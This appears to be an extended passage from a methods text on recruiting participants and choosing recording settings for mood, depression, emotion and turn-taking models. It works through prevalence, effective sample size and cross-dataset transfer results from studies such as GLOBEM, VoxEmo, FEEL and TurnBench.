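Suppose a model scores 90% on group A and 60% on group B. Its overall score is 88.5% if 95% of the test set comes from group A, and 75% if the groups are equal in size. Two teams could publish these figures for the same model and seem to disagree. A team that recruits more of group B for fairness will lower its overall score, and may look worse than a rival that did not.

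The 95/5 test set also gives an imprecise estimate of the model's accuracy in group B, because only ten of its 200 people belong to that group. If the model is right about six of them, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 26% to 88%.

Few researchers check for such differences. *Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of sensing research from 2018 to 2022 in which only 5% of studies looked for harm to people with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those considered only gender and age. Zhang and colleagues evaluated models of student mental health with attention to disability, immigration status and whether students were the first in their family to attend college, and found evidence of harm linked to these identities. When they tried to reduce the harm for one attribute, they introduced it for others. A team that changes a model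 to reduce harm to one group should therefore check the other groups again.

Recruitment also determines how common a condition is in the sample and so, as with Ana's team's model, how many of the flags are correct. Many studies of illness recruit about as many patients as healthy people, because that gives the model plenty of examples of both. Take a screening model with 85% sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and 85% specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag). If a share $\pi$ of the people screened are ill, the share of positive results that are correct is

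$$\frac{0.85\,\pi}{0.85\,\pi+0.15\,(1-\pi)}$$

When half the sample is ill, 85% of positive results are correct, compared with only 23% when 5% of the sample is ill. Even a sample of ordinary students can have a prevalence closer to 50% than to 5%. In *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 47% of the students' weekly reports met the threshold for at least mild symptoms.

Anyone who knows the local prevalence can make this correction, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may well change. A clinic supplies people ill enough to have sought help, and researchers often choose healthy volunteers with no history of mental illness. That leaves out the people in between, who are hardest to classify. If sensitivity falls to 60% among the milder cases in the general population, only 17% of positive results will be correct.

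### Many recordings of few people

Teams often describe a dataset by its number of clips, which can make a small group of people look like a large sample. Suppose $n$ people contribute $m$ clips each, and the team wants an average over clips, such as the model's error rate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single clip's value and $\rho$ the correlation between two clips of the same person. The variance of the average is

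$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

because every clip shares part of its variation with the other $m-1$ clips of that person. An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent clips would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For twenty people with 500 clips each and a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 clips carry as much information about the average as $10{,}000/150.7$, or about 66, independent clips.

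Recording the same people for longer hardly helps. With only 50 clips each, the twenty people would already provide the equivalent of 64 independent clips, and more recording could never raise that above $n/\rho$, which is 67. Recording 200 people with 50 clips each also gives 10,000 clips, but these are equivalent to about 637 independent ones. The effective sample is even smaller when the label belongs to the person, as Ana's questionnaire score does, because twenty people then supply only twenty labels.

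The formula applies to estimating averages. In training, extra clips of one person may still help a model learn how much that person varies. For testing, though, the budget is nearly always better spent on more people. The Mexican part of the eight-country study has almost the same numbers as the example, with 20 students and 11,662 mood reports. At a correlation of 0.3, those reports would also be equivalent to about 66 independent ones.

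### Mood and depression from phone data

Phones can record where people go, how much they move and when they use the screen, without effort from the owner. Many early studies used such data to detect depression in small groups of students, with encouraging results. Müller and colleagues tested whether the method would work as well in a larger, more mixed group.

They used the same app and procedure in two samples. One was 57 students at a university in the northeastern United States, who remained from 112 recruits after the team removed those with an incomplete survey or too few location records. The other was the 5,262 app users. From two weeks of GPS data per person, the team computed 170 features, such as the number of places visited and the share of time spent at home. They labelled people as positive if their answers to the app's symptom questions indicated at least mild depression.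 They then trained and tested separate models in each sample. The AUROC was 0.82 among the students and 0.57 among the app users. In the larger sample, a model given only demographic facts such as age and gender did slightly better, at 0.59.

Each sample had its own model, and GPS data still predicted depression much less well in the mixed sample. The gap therefore did not come from applying a student model to other adults. One possible reason for the gap is that students at one university share a timetable and a campus, so a student who stays at home is doing something unusual. Adults in general may stay at home because of depression, a small child, a remote job or flu.

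Müller and colleagues also trained separate models for groups of similar people within the large sample, such as young women or city residents of one age group, using only groups of at least 50. The average AUROC was 0.52, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Grouping people by similar movement patterns did not help either, which suggests that variety was not the whole problem. The shared campus may matter more than shared demographics, but the student result could also be partly luck. Its published margin of ±0.03 comes from splitting the same 57 people 100 times. By a standard approximation, the margin for a new sample of 57 would be about ±0.11 if half of them were depressed. That is too small to explain the whole gap, but the samples also differed in timing. The students took part in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic was closing campuses, and the app users took part before March.

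For GLOBEM, Xu and colleagues recorded undergraduates at the same university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The dataset contains 705 person-years from 497 people. They deliberately recruited more students from minority groups; 24% of the data came from immigrants and 9% from people with a disability. They then compared 18 algorithms, including nine from earlier studies of depression detection.

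The best algorithm reached a balanced accuracy of 0.691 when trained on the first 80% of each person's data and tested on the remaining 20%. The same algorithm scored 0.502, which is chance level, when trained on three years and tested on the fourth. No algorithm scored above 0.547 on a held-out year. Broad recruitment within one university evidently did not keep the models accurate a year later. The pandemic was partly responsible, since daily steps fell by nearly half, but the years also differed in other ways. A small model identified which of the four years a recording came from with 91% accuracy, using a single day's features.

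Meegahapola and colleagues tested whether models that predict mood from phone data work outside the country they were trained in. Students reported their mood on a five-point scale up to about twenty times a day for four weeks in autumn 2020, and a model used ten minutes of phone data around each report to predict whether the mood was negative. On new students from the same country, the models had an average AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so there was hardly any performance to lose in other countries. Average AUROCs there were between 0.46 and 0.55. Mexico had the best same-country result, 0.62, but the standard deviation across repeated tests was 0.21, and each test would have used about four students.

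Performance differed between home and abroad only after the team added half of each test student's own reports to the training data, a step they call partial personalisation. The AUROC then rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 at home, but only to between 0.66 and 0.73 abroad.

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from students at one Korean university who wore fitness trackers and answered about seven questionnaires a day between 2020 and 2022. Averaged over mood, arousal, stress and disturbance, the best AUROC was 0.598 on the same students' later data, 0.568 on new students and 0.542 on another year's group. The table compares the three datasets. Their measures differ, but 0.5 is chance for all of them.

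| Dataset and target | Same people, other reports | New people, same place and period | Another year or country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBEM, depression (best balanced accuracy) | 0.69 | – | 0.55 |
| EmoPhone, mood and stress (best AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Eight countries, negative mood (average AUROC) | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.55 |

All three samples consist of students, so the table probably understates how hard it is to move to older people or people with jobs. Even students are not sampled very well. The review *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, which covers only undergraduates, rates the quality of the evidence as very low, partly because most of the datasets do not seem to represent college students adequately.

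### Personalisation and pooled data as remedies

Partial personalisation raised the average in the eight-country study from 0.51 to 0.85, but much of that gain may not survive in real use. The team divided each student's reports so that both halves had the same mix of moods, and does not describe keeping them in chronological order. A report from 10:00 could therefore be in the training data and the one from 10:30 in the test data, when the student was still in the same room and mood. A model could also learn to recognise a student who is often unhappy and repeat the usual answer. Phone data make people easy to recognise. In GLOBEM, a simple model picked the right person-year out of 705 with 46% accuracy after seeing 50 days from each.

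In EmoPhone, where the test data always came later than the training data, training on data from the same person improved performance by only about 0.03. This benefit also seems to fade over time. When Xu and colleagues trained models on students who took part in more than one year and tested them on the same students in a different year, the best balanced accuracy was 0.573.

Personalisation also requires work from the user. Students in the eight-country study sent an average of about 490 reports each, so personalising a model with half of them means a student must answer about 240 mood questions before it works. Someone willing to answer that many questions has less need of a model. The drivers' app could not use the method for a driver's first screening, because it would have no earlier diagnosis to learn from.

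Pooling data from many places requires nothing from the user, but it has had mixed results. When Meegahapola and colleagues trained on seven countries and tested on the eighth, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, with no clear gain over training on one country. With partial personalisation, a model trained on pooled data from Italy, Denmark and the United Kingdom reached 0.89, better than models trained on Italy or Denmark alone. For China, India and Mongolia, the pooled model reached 0.79, worse than the model trained on Mongolia alone. The team suggests that daily life is more alike across the three European countries, though several of the national samples are too small to be sure. Wang and colleagues, summarising an earlier study by Adler and colleagues, likewise report that pooling sometimes helped but did not consistently solve the problem.

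One compromise is to share part of a model across countries and let each country adapt the rest. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) tested this on six of the same eight countries, leaving out Italy and Mongolia because of missing or corrupted data. Each country trained one network on features available everywhere and another on features that only it had, and shared only the first. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.744 on students the model had not seen, and better results than from pooled training.

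If that result holds up, it is the strongest evidence here that adapting to a country can replace adapting to a person, but there are reasons to wait for a second test. Two other methods that adapt to each country stayed near 0.5, and the new method scored between 0.55 and 0.63 in that comparison. The higher figure comes from a search over several network designs and training schedules. After cleaning, the data covered 167 students, with 17 in Denmark, so each Danish test involved three or four people. The inputs also include latitude and longitude, which may help among students of one university but would mean little at another.

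Some recent systems avoid training on a labelled sample. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model two weeks of a person's data from each of two periods, the person's first questionnaire answers and a summary of published findings about behaviour and mental health. The model then classifies the person's symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse. Ji and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of models trained on labelled data. Comparing people with their own past also avoids treating 500 steps as a bad sign in someone who never walks much. But the published findings came from studies whose participants were often students, so the choice of people still affects the output. A team also still needs a suitable sample to find out for whom the system works.

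### Speech recognition by speaker group

Many systems that analyse conversation start from an automatic transcript, so its errors carry over into the analysis. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The excerpts were matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate was at least 50% for more than a fifth of the excerpts from Black speakers and for fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

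The two groups lived in different places and talked about different things, which could have explained the gap, so the team compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap remained. They concluded that the systems had more trouble with the sound of the speech than with its vocabulary or grammar, probably because the training audio contained too few Black speakers. A test set in which white speakers supplied 95% of the speech would have hidden most of the gap, since the average error rate would have been about 20%.

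*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found a different kind of error in OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes inserted whole phrases that nobody had spoken. This happened in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of segments from other speakers. It happened more often in recordings with long silences. This is a problem for research on depression, because depressed people may pause more, and their transcripts would then contain more invented words than other people's.

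These figures describe software from 2019 and 2023, and developers have replaced much of it since. A team that relies on transcripts should measure its software's error rate on its own speakers by transcribing a few minutes from each person by hand and comparing the error rates between groups. Fifty speakers with two minutes each will give a better estimate than five speakers with twenty minutes each because, as in the example of twenty people with 500 clips, more speech from the same person adds less information than speech from someone new.

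## Choosing between posed, prompted and spontaneous behaviour

Once the team has found its speakers, it has to decide what they should do while the phone records them. It could pay actors to sound depressed, which would produce posed behaviour, performed on instruction. It could ask drivers a fixed set of questions, which would produce prompted behaviour, a response to a task or stimulus. Or it could record the calls that drivers already make to the depot, which are spontaneous behaviour because they would happen without the study.

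Many papers use "spontaneous" for prompted behaviour as well. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) describes how the creators of face databases obtain expressions. To get posed ones, they tell people which facial muscles to move, name an emotion for them to show, or give them a short scenario to act out. Some ask people to recall an event from their own lives and perform the feeling, so a posed expression can include some real emotion. To get "spontaneous" ones, they show people films or pictures, or have them play a video game or touch an object. People react in their own way, but to something an experimenter chose.

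### What changes with the kind of behaviour

People who pose an expression want others to recognise it, so they tend to exaggerate. Posed and unposed expressions also differ in how long they last and how symmetrical they are, partly because separate nerve pathways control deliberate and involuntary facial movements. A model given only still images cannot use the difference in duration.

Unposed behaviour is also more likely to mix expressions of different emotions. In three of the databases that Krumhuber and colleagues examined, software classified prompted surprise and fear as happiness in 50% to 91% of cases, probably because the people in the clips were smiling. Someone startled in a laboratory may well laugh about it, and the clip then shows both the fright and the laugh under a single label.

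The frequency of each emotion changes too. A team can ask actors for equal numbers of angry and neutral clips, but most conversations contain little anger. If a model learned from equal numbers, its users have to adjust its output for the true frequencies. Writing $P_D$ for the dataset and $P_U$ for the setting of use, as before, the odds of anger in use are

$$\frac{P_U(\text{angry}\mid x)}{P_U(\text{neutral}\mid x)}=\frac{P_D(\text{angry}\mid x)}{P_D(\text{neutral}\mid x)}\times\frac{P_U(\text{angry})}{P_U(\text{neutral})}$$

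Suppose the model gives a clip a 90% probability of being angry, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one clip in 50 is angry where the model is used, the odds become 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. This correction assumes that angry clips sound the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when the training clips come from actors.

Finally, even spontaneous behaviour may change when people know they are being recorded. Researchers normally need consent, so the drivers would know their calls were being recorded and might complain less about their manager. A podcast guest is talking to an audience. Someone watching a sad film alone in a laboratory may hold back tears because of the camera. The comparisons below do not isolate this effect, because awareness changes along with the task, the place and the equipment.

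### What control buys and what it costs

With posed behaviour, the team knows the intended emotion before recording and can do without annotators. It can keep the signal clean by seating everyone in front of the same camera in the same light, and make recordings comparable by having every actor say the same sentence in every emotion. The words then carry no information about the emotion, so a model has to rely on the voice.

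But training on such recordings does not reward a model for using what people say. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested speech language models, which take a recording and a written instruction and answer in text. Telling Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words before naming the emotion lowered its macro F1 on 22 of 28 collections of acted speech, including by 46.7 points on CREMA-D, in which actors speak set sentences. The same instruction improved its results on six of seven collections of natural speech, presumably because the words were informative. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 did worse with the transcript on all seven, so not every model can use the words.

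In posed data, the label records what the team asked an actor to show, so the model learns how actors think an emotion looks or sounds. Such data may be tolerable for surprise but are close to useless for depression, because an actor who can play a sad person for ten minutes still cannot reproduce the effects of a month's illness on speech.

Prompting lets the team control the stimulus but not the response. If a film meant to frighten people bores one of them, the label "fear" is wrong for that person. The team can ask people afterwards what they felt, but then has to rely on their reports.

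### Posed and prompted faces

Krumhuber and colleagues compared nine databases of posed face videos with five of prompted ones, all from laboratories. For 162 clips, 124 people divided 100 points among six emotions, "other" and "neutral", and the commercial program FACET analysed the same clips. The people and the program each recognised the labelled emotion about 65% of the time, and both did better on posed clips. People rated the posed clips as more intense (4.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and less natural (3.7 against 4.9).

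The team then ran FACET on all 3,812 clips labelled with one of the six emotions. It correctly classified about 70% of the posed clips and 45% of the prompted ones. UT Dallas, the easiest of the prompted databases, raises the prompted figure because it supplied 961 of the 2,188 prompted clips. Weighting every database equally widens the gap, with about 67% of posed clips and 38% of prompted clips classified correctly.

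Posed faces also came closer to the textbook combination of movements for each emotion, such as raised cheeks and lip corners for happiness. How closely a face matched this combination explained about 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right. But FACET measured both the movements and the emotions, so some of this link may come from the program itself.

The averages hide large differences among databases of the same kind, as six of the fourteen show.

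| Database | Kind of behaviour | FACET correct | Head movement (higher means more) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed | 97% | 5.1 | 6.0 s |
| CK | Posed | 97% | 5.3 | 0.7 s |
| GEMEP | Posed, actors playing scenarios | 34% | 29.5 | 2.3 s |
| UT Dallas | Prompted | 58% | 5.7 | 6.0 s |
| DISFA | Prompted | 35% | 10.0 | 26.9 s |
| DynEmo | Prompted | 26% | 32.5 | 98.9 s |

GEMEP's actors were posing, but viewers rated their expressions among the most natural, and FACET did worse on them than on UT Dallas. The actors also moved their heads a lot. Across the databases, sideways head tilt and head movement were associated with lower accuracy, so part of the gap between posed and prompted faces may come from head movement. Better tracking could remove that part, but probably not the whole gap, because human viewers also found the prompted clips harder, and people have little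 trouble following a moving head.

Newer models still do much better on laboratory video than on video recorded elsewhere. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 92.5% on two laboratory collections, MMI and Oulu-CASIA. The best results on two large collections from outside the laboratory, FERV39k and MAFW, are 52.6% and 58.5%. These percentages don't all use the same measure, but the difference is too large for that to be the main reason.

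### Images found online

The largest face datasets consist of images from the web, which papers often describe as "in the wild". The phrase refers to where the collectors found a picture, but the person in it may still have been posing. People smile for photographs, and a search for "angry face" can return models pretending to be angry. In *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) warn that web collections such as AffectNet and FER2013 may mix natural and posed expressions. They also find that happy and neutral faces dominate the large web collections, while fear and disgust are scarce.

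Other sources have similar problems. The images in SFEW are stills of actors, found by searching film subtitles. ElderReact and EmoReact use clips from a YouTube channel that films people's reactions to videos. Gaya-Morey and colleagues count both as spontaneous, but the channel chose the videos, filmed the reactions for an audience and edited the footage.

This affects how to read cross-dataset tests. Georgiou and colleagues report results for S2D, a model that recognises expressions in still images. When trained on RAF-DB, it correctly classifies 92.21% of other RAF-DB images, but when trained on AffectNet, it correctly classifies only 76.16% of them. Its accuracy on AffectNet is 66.42% when trained on AffectNet and 47.57% when trained on RAF-DB.

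Both collections come from the web, so neither drop measures the effect of moving from posed to spontaneous faces. Georgiou and colleagues attribute such drops to differences in people, cameras, recording conditions, intensity of expression and labelling rules. A 16-point drop could come from any combination of these. Labelling is inconsistent even within AffectNet, where two annotators chose the same label for only 60.7% of the images they both judged.

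Tests of another network trained on RAF-DB support the same conclusion. It reached 71% accuracy on CK+, an extended version of CK, but only 50% on JAFFE, although both consist largely of posed laboratory pictures. JAFFE shows ten Japanese women, so the gap may have more to do with who is pictured than with posing. When researchers adapted the network using unlabelled pictures from each test dataset, accuracy rose to 85% on CK+, but only from 67% to 69% on ExpW, another web collection. Much of the original drop in accuracy on CK+ may therefore have come from how the pictures look.

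Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained two networks on each of 24 datasets and tested them on all the others. Networks trained on RaFD, a set of posed laboratory photographs, had an average F1 of 0.98 on held-out RaFD images and 0.45 on the other datasets. Those trained on AffectNet averaged 0.56 on AffectNet images and 0.61 on the other datasets, the best transfer of any dataset. A network trained on varied images with some doubtful labels can therefore score low on its own dataset and still transfer well to others.

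AffectNet is also by far the largest of the datasets, with about 440,000 images, so its size, rather than natural behaviour, may explain this result. Training on KDEF, which has fewer than 5,000 posed photographs, gave an average of 0.46 on other datasets, the same as training on the 15,000 web images of RAF-DB. But this comparison favours KDEF, because 13 of the 24 datasets are posed laboratory collections, which raises the average of a model that handles posed faces well.

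Models trained on the four datasets that Gaya-Morey and colleagues class as spontaneous scored poorly, with F1 between 0.22 and 0.48 on images from the same dataset and between 0.10 and 0.20 on other datasets. The team concludes that spontaneous expressions are harder to recognise and that these datasets do not suit recognition from stills. However, the way they prepared the data could explain much of the poor performance. All four datasets were small video collections, and for three of them the team took five evenly spaced frames from each clip and labelled every frame with the clip's expression. If a person looked surprised for one second of a ten-second clip, most of the frames labelled "surprise" would show a neutral face.

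### Acted, broadcast and podcast speech

VoxEmo covers 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Of these collections, 28 are acted and seven come from podcasts, television and other media. Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned on each collection in turn, had an average macro F1 of 66.0 on the acted collections and 40.1 on the others.

Some of that difference comes from how the collections were built. The labels for acted speech mostly record what the actor intended, while those for natural speech record what listeners heard. Some acted collections also have so few speakers that the same voices appear in training and testing. TESS, on which the model scored 99.9, has two speakers. Natural speech is not always hard to classify. A conventional model cited by Zhang and colleagues scored 88.4 on 400 clips from Urdu talk shows, labelled with four emotions, although Qwen2-Audio scored only 35.5 on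 the same clips.

They also fine-tuned the model on one English collection and tested it on another. CREMA-D consists of acted sentences and IEMOCAP of acted dialogues. MELD comes from a television comedy, so its speakers are actors too. MSP-Podcast comes from podcasts. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro F1.

| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D (6 emotions) | IEMOCAP (4) | MELD (7) | MSP-Podcast (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
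| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The scores depend much more on the test collection than on the training collection. On podcasts, a model trained on CREMA-D's acted sentences scored only 3.4 points lower than one trained on podcasts, and a model fine-tuned on MELD scored higher than both. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the podcast test itself, which has eight categories and labels from listeners. A researcher who saw only the CREMA-D model's scores, 91.1 on CREMA-D and 25.8 on podcasts, might wrongly blame acted training data for the whole drop.

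These results may make acted data look more useful than it is. Qwen2-Audio had already learned from 370,000 hours of audio, which may include some of these collections, and fine-tuning changed less than 0.15% of its parameters. A model that learned only from acted speech could transfer much worse. Unlike Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 always scored lower on MELD and MSP-Podcast after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on one of the other collections than it had before fine-tuning. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might not follow either pattern.

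Models trained on more natural speech can also fail on acted speech. In *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ismail (2025) trained a small model on IEMOCAP, part of which the actors improvised, and tested it on RAVDESS, in which actors perform short scripted sentences. The model was 46.6% accurate, recognising 99% of the angry clips, 55% of the neutral and 27% of the sad. Given the reported average over the four classes, it must have recognised almost none of the happy clips, most of which it labelled angry.

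Ismail suggests that the actors in RAVDESS exaggerate so much that the model can only distinguish excited voices from calm ones. The model's errors fit this explanation, but the two collections also differ in speakers and equipment, and the experiment did not separate these causes. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the model's 75.5% score on IEMOCAP came from a test that could include voices from its training data. A similar model scored about 60% when tested on new speakers.

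Ismail also added CREMA-D's acted speech to the training data and tested on new IEMOCAP speakers. F1 rose by 5.4 points for neutral speech and fell by 2.9 for sadness, perhaps because CREMA-D's actors play sadness more intensely. The standard deviation between test sessions was about 3 to 6 points for these two emotions, so neither change is firm evidence of an effect.

### Skin and pulse signals

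*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) brings together 19 datasets of pulse and electrodermal activity (how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating). People can fake a frown more easily than a change in sweating, so the laboratory datasets in FEEL are mostly prompted, using film clips, mental arithmetic or public speaking. Three datasets come from what the team calls constrained settings, such as online job interviews and exercise sessions. Four come from real life: nurses at work, students during a 13-week course, people with alcohol use disorders, and volunteers over five ordinary days.

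Singh and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person was calm or aroused and whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. They trained the models on datasets from one kind of setting and tested them on datasets from another. They also tested transfer within a setting by leaving out one dataset at a time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Real life | 0.88 |
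| Real life | Laboratory | 0.79 |
| Real life | Constrained | 0.78 |
| Laboratory | Real life or constrained | 0.76 |
| Laboratory | Another laboratory dataset | about 0.5 |
| Real life | Another real-life dataset | 0.49 |

At face value, these results contradict the claim that laboratory data never transfer. Oddly, they also show better transfer between settings than within them. One possible explanation is that each figure is the best result across several models, combinations of signals and prediction tasks. The tests within a setting used only two kinds of model, so they had fewer chances of a high score.

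The classes are also very uneven. Dapper, the dataset of five ordinary days, has 2,694 unpleasant segments and 307 pleasant ones, and it supplies about 70% of all the real-life segments. Across the four real-life datasets there are 3,010 unpleasant segments and 1,272 pleasant ones. A model that always answers "unpleasant" would have an F1 for that class of

$$\frac{2\times3{,}010}{2\times3{,}010+1{,}272}\approx0.83$$

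If the 0.88 is the F1 for the more common class, it is only slightly better than the score of a model that always predicts that class. If it is the average F1 over both classes, it is an excellent result, because the same model would score only 0.41.

Another doubt is that the datasets were labelled differently. The real-life datasets use people's own reports of how they felt. For one of the constrained datasets, Singh and colleagues inferred some labels from exercise, counting steady cycling at up to 85 turns of the pedals a minute as pleasant and faster cycling as unpleasant. A model trained on such labels may partly detect effort. It could still do well on real-life data if people who are exerting themselves also tend to report feeling worse, but it would not be recognising emotion in the sense most users expect.

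The poor transfer among real-life datasets is easier to understand, because a hospital shift and a university lecture have little in common except that both take place outside a laboratory. This was the objection to "real world" as a specification. Scores within single datasets do not depend consistently on the setting either. In distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant, the best model scored 0.98 on WESAD, a laboratory dataset of 15 people, and 0.94 on Dapper, but only 0.41 on the student dataset.

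Models trained on acted or laboratory data can transfer to other settings. Acted speech was nearly as good as podcasts for training Qwen2-Audio to recognise emotion in podcasts, and some models trained on skin and pulse signals recorded in the laboratory seem to work elsewhere. But laboratory scores are a poor guide to which models will transfer. Training on RaFD gave a score of 0.98 on RaFD itself but only 0.45 on other datasets.

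### Choosing a setting for a given use

The drivers' app will ask people five questions at home, so its input will be prompted behaviour. The most useful recordings are therefore of drivers answering the same five questions on their own phones. Their calls to the depot would be more natural but less like the speech the app will process. An app that asks people recovering from facial paralysis to raise their eyebrows needs recordings of posed movements. A system that analyses calls to a crisis line needs recordings of real calls, because callers will cry, shout or fall silent in ways that no list of questions would bring out.

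Some behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. A team that wants to detect panic attacks in drivers cannot provoke them in traffic, and it might record for a year without capturing one. It can reasonably train on acted attacks or sessions in a driving simulator, but it should save every genuine case for testing. Even then, it can make only modest claims. If the model detects ten out of ten genuine attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate extends down to about 69%.

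If natural recordings are obtainable but expensive, a team can train on a mixture of acted and natural recordings and spend most of its money on a test set recorded where the model will be used. It should check the results for each class separately, since acted recordings may improve recognition of one emotion and worsen it for another.

A team unsure whether the cheaper of two settings is good enough can record the same people in both, with the same phone and the same labels, so that differences in people, equipment or labelling cannot explain a difference in the results. Suppose 40 drivers answer the questions once in a depot office and once at home, and the model is right about 34 of them in the office and 28 at home. It is right about eight drivers only in the office and about two only at home. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11%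 of the time, so 40 drivers are too few to tell whether the setting matters. With 80 drivers and a split of 16 to 4, the probability would be about 1%. Half the drivers should start at home, because people may answer the same questions differently the second time.

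## Choosing which conversations to record

The drivers' app plays recorded questions, so nobody responds to what the driver says. Suppose the firm now wants an app that can hold a conversation, asking follow-up questions, waiting while a driver thinks, and continuing to talk when the driver murmurs "mm-hm". The team needs recordings of conversations, and what happens in a conversation depends on more than one person. How long people talk and how soon they reply vary with the medium, how well they know each other, what they are doing and how many people are present. A model that learned its timing from quick, chatty callers might cut off a depressed driver who pauses for two seconds in the middle of a sentence.

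### What changes the rhythm of a conversation

On the telephone, people can judge when a turn is ending only from words and tone of voice. In the same room, they can also see where the speaker is looking. *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection* (Berner, Åström and colleagues, 2026) cites Tian, Liu and Wang, who found shorter transitions between speakers and more overlap face to face than on screen. A video call shows faces, but it is hard to tell where the other person is looking, and the network may delay the sound.

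Faces add some information about when speakers will give up the turn, but not much when the sound is good. When Berner and colleagues gave a turn-taking model data on faces, gaze and posture from face-to-face conversations, its accuracy at predicting whether a speaker would continue after a silence rose from 76.4% to 78.3%. Speakers smiled more just before giving up the turn than before carrying on.

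How people talk also depends on their relationship. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) summarises earlier research in which people who knew each other were more comfortable talking at the same time and relied more on gestures and shared language, while strangers tended to speak more formally and take turns in a more orderly way. Berner and colleagues cite work by Cavalcanti and Skantze in which the habits of individuals and pairs accounted for most of the variation in how quickly speakers followed each other. A hundred hours of recordings of the same ten pairs therefore captures the timing habits of only those ten pairs.

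In a conversation between two people, the listener will speak next, but in a group of four, a model must predict which of the three listeners will speak. A group of four may also split into two conversations. Most recordings that developers use for voice models have two speakers, so they contain no examples of either problem.

### Six types of conversation in TurnBench

The effect of the task is easier to study, because researchers can assign tasks. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TURNBENCH*, recorded 154 English dialogues, about 30 hours in all, between 106 voice actors in 53 pairs. The actors sat in separate soundproof studio booths. Before each recording, they received one of six conversation types and a starting topic. Nobody told them to interrupt or to say "mm-hm", and they were free to change the subject.

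Three annotators then labelled every stretch of sound as, for example, a turn, an interruption or a backchannel. The last column of the table gives the share of their labelled events that matched the consensus. Consensus required at least two annotators to choose the same label and nearly the same start and end times.

| Type | Mean turn | Backchannels per minute | Interruptions per minute | Overlap per dialogue | Events kept |
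|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | 10.0 s | 3.1 | 2.5 | 20 s | 83.5% |
| Casual | 8.1 s | 5.2 | 2.1 | 30 s | 83.6% |
| Collaborative | 7.9 s | 4.0 | 2.6 | 38 s | 84.9% |
| Instructional | 10.5 s | 4.3 | 1.5 | 13 s | 89.1% |
| Narrative | 10.2 s | 4.8 | 1.5 | 23 s | 87.8% |
| Task-oriented | 8.9 s | 5.0 | 1.8 | 17 s | 87.8% |

People solving a problem together overlapped about three times as much as an expert teaching a learner. Casual talk contained two-thirds more backchannels than argument. These differences fit common sense, but each type has only 20 to 32 dialogues, and each pair recorded about three dialogues on average, so some of the variation between types may come from differences between pairs.

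The studio conversations in TurnBench have almost the same pace as those in Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls from the early 1990s, at 205 words a minute compared with 198. When one speaker waits for the other to finish, the median gap is 0.38 seconds in TurnBench and 0.36 in Switchboard, and the median pause within one person's speech is 0.51 seconds in both. But 64% of changes of speaker in TurnBench begin while the other person is still talking, compared with 43% in Switchboard, and interruptions are more than twice as frequent.

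Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra overlap to their choice of conversation types. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in speakers and equipment, and software derived Switchboard's events from word timings, while people labelled TurnBench's. The similar gaps are reassuring about using voice actors, at least for timing. The medium could still make a difference, because several things changed at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

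### Fourteen systems on the same conversations

Jiang and colleagues used 116 of the dialogues to test 14 systems on two tasks. The systems had to detect the end of a turn, when a machine should reply, without mistaking a pause for the end. Twelve of them also had to detect interruptions, when a machine should stop talking, without reacting to a backchannel or a noise. A detection counted if it came between a quarter of a second before the labelled moment and three seconds after it.

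The simplest system fires whenever the sound level crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Realtime service has a mode that waits for a set length of silence. Kyutai's detector also uses the words. Voice activity projection, the method from the first section that predicts who will speak over the next two seconds, performed best among the systems that kept false alarms low. The team tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Live, a complete conversational model, by playing it one side of each recorded conversation and noting when it began to reply.

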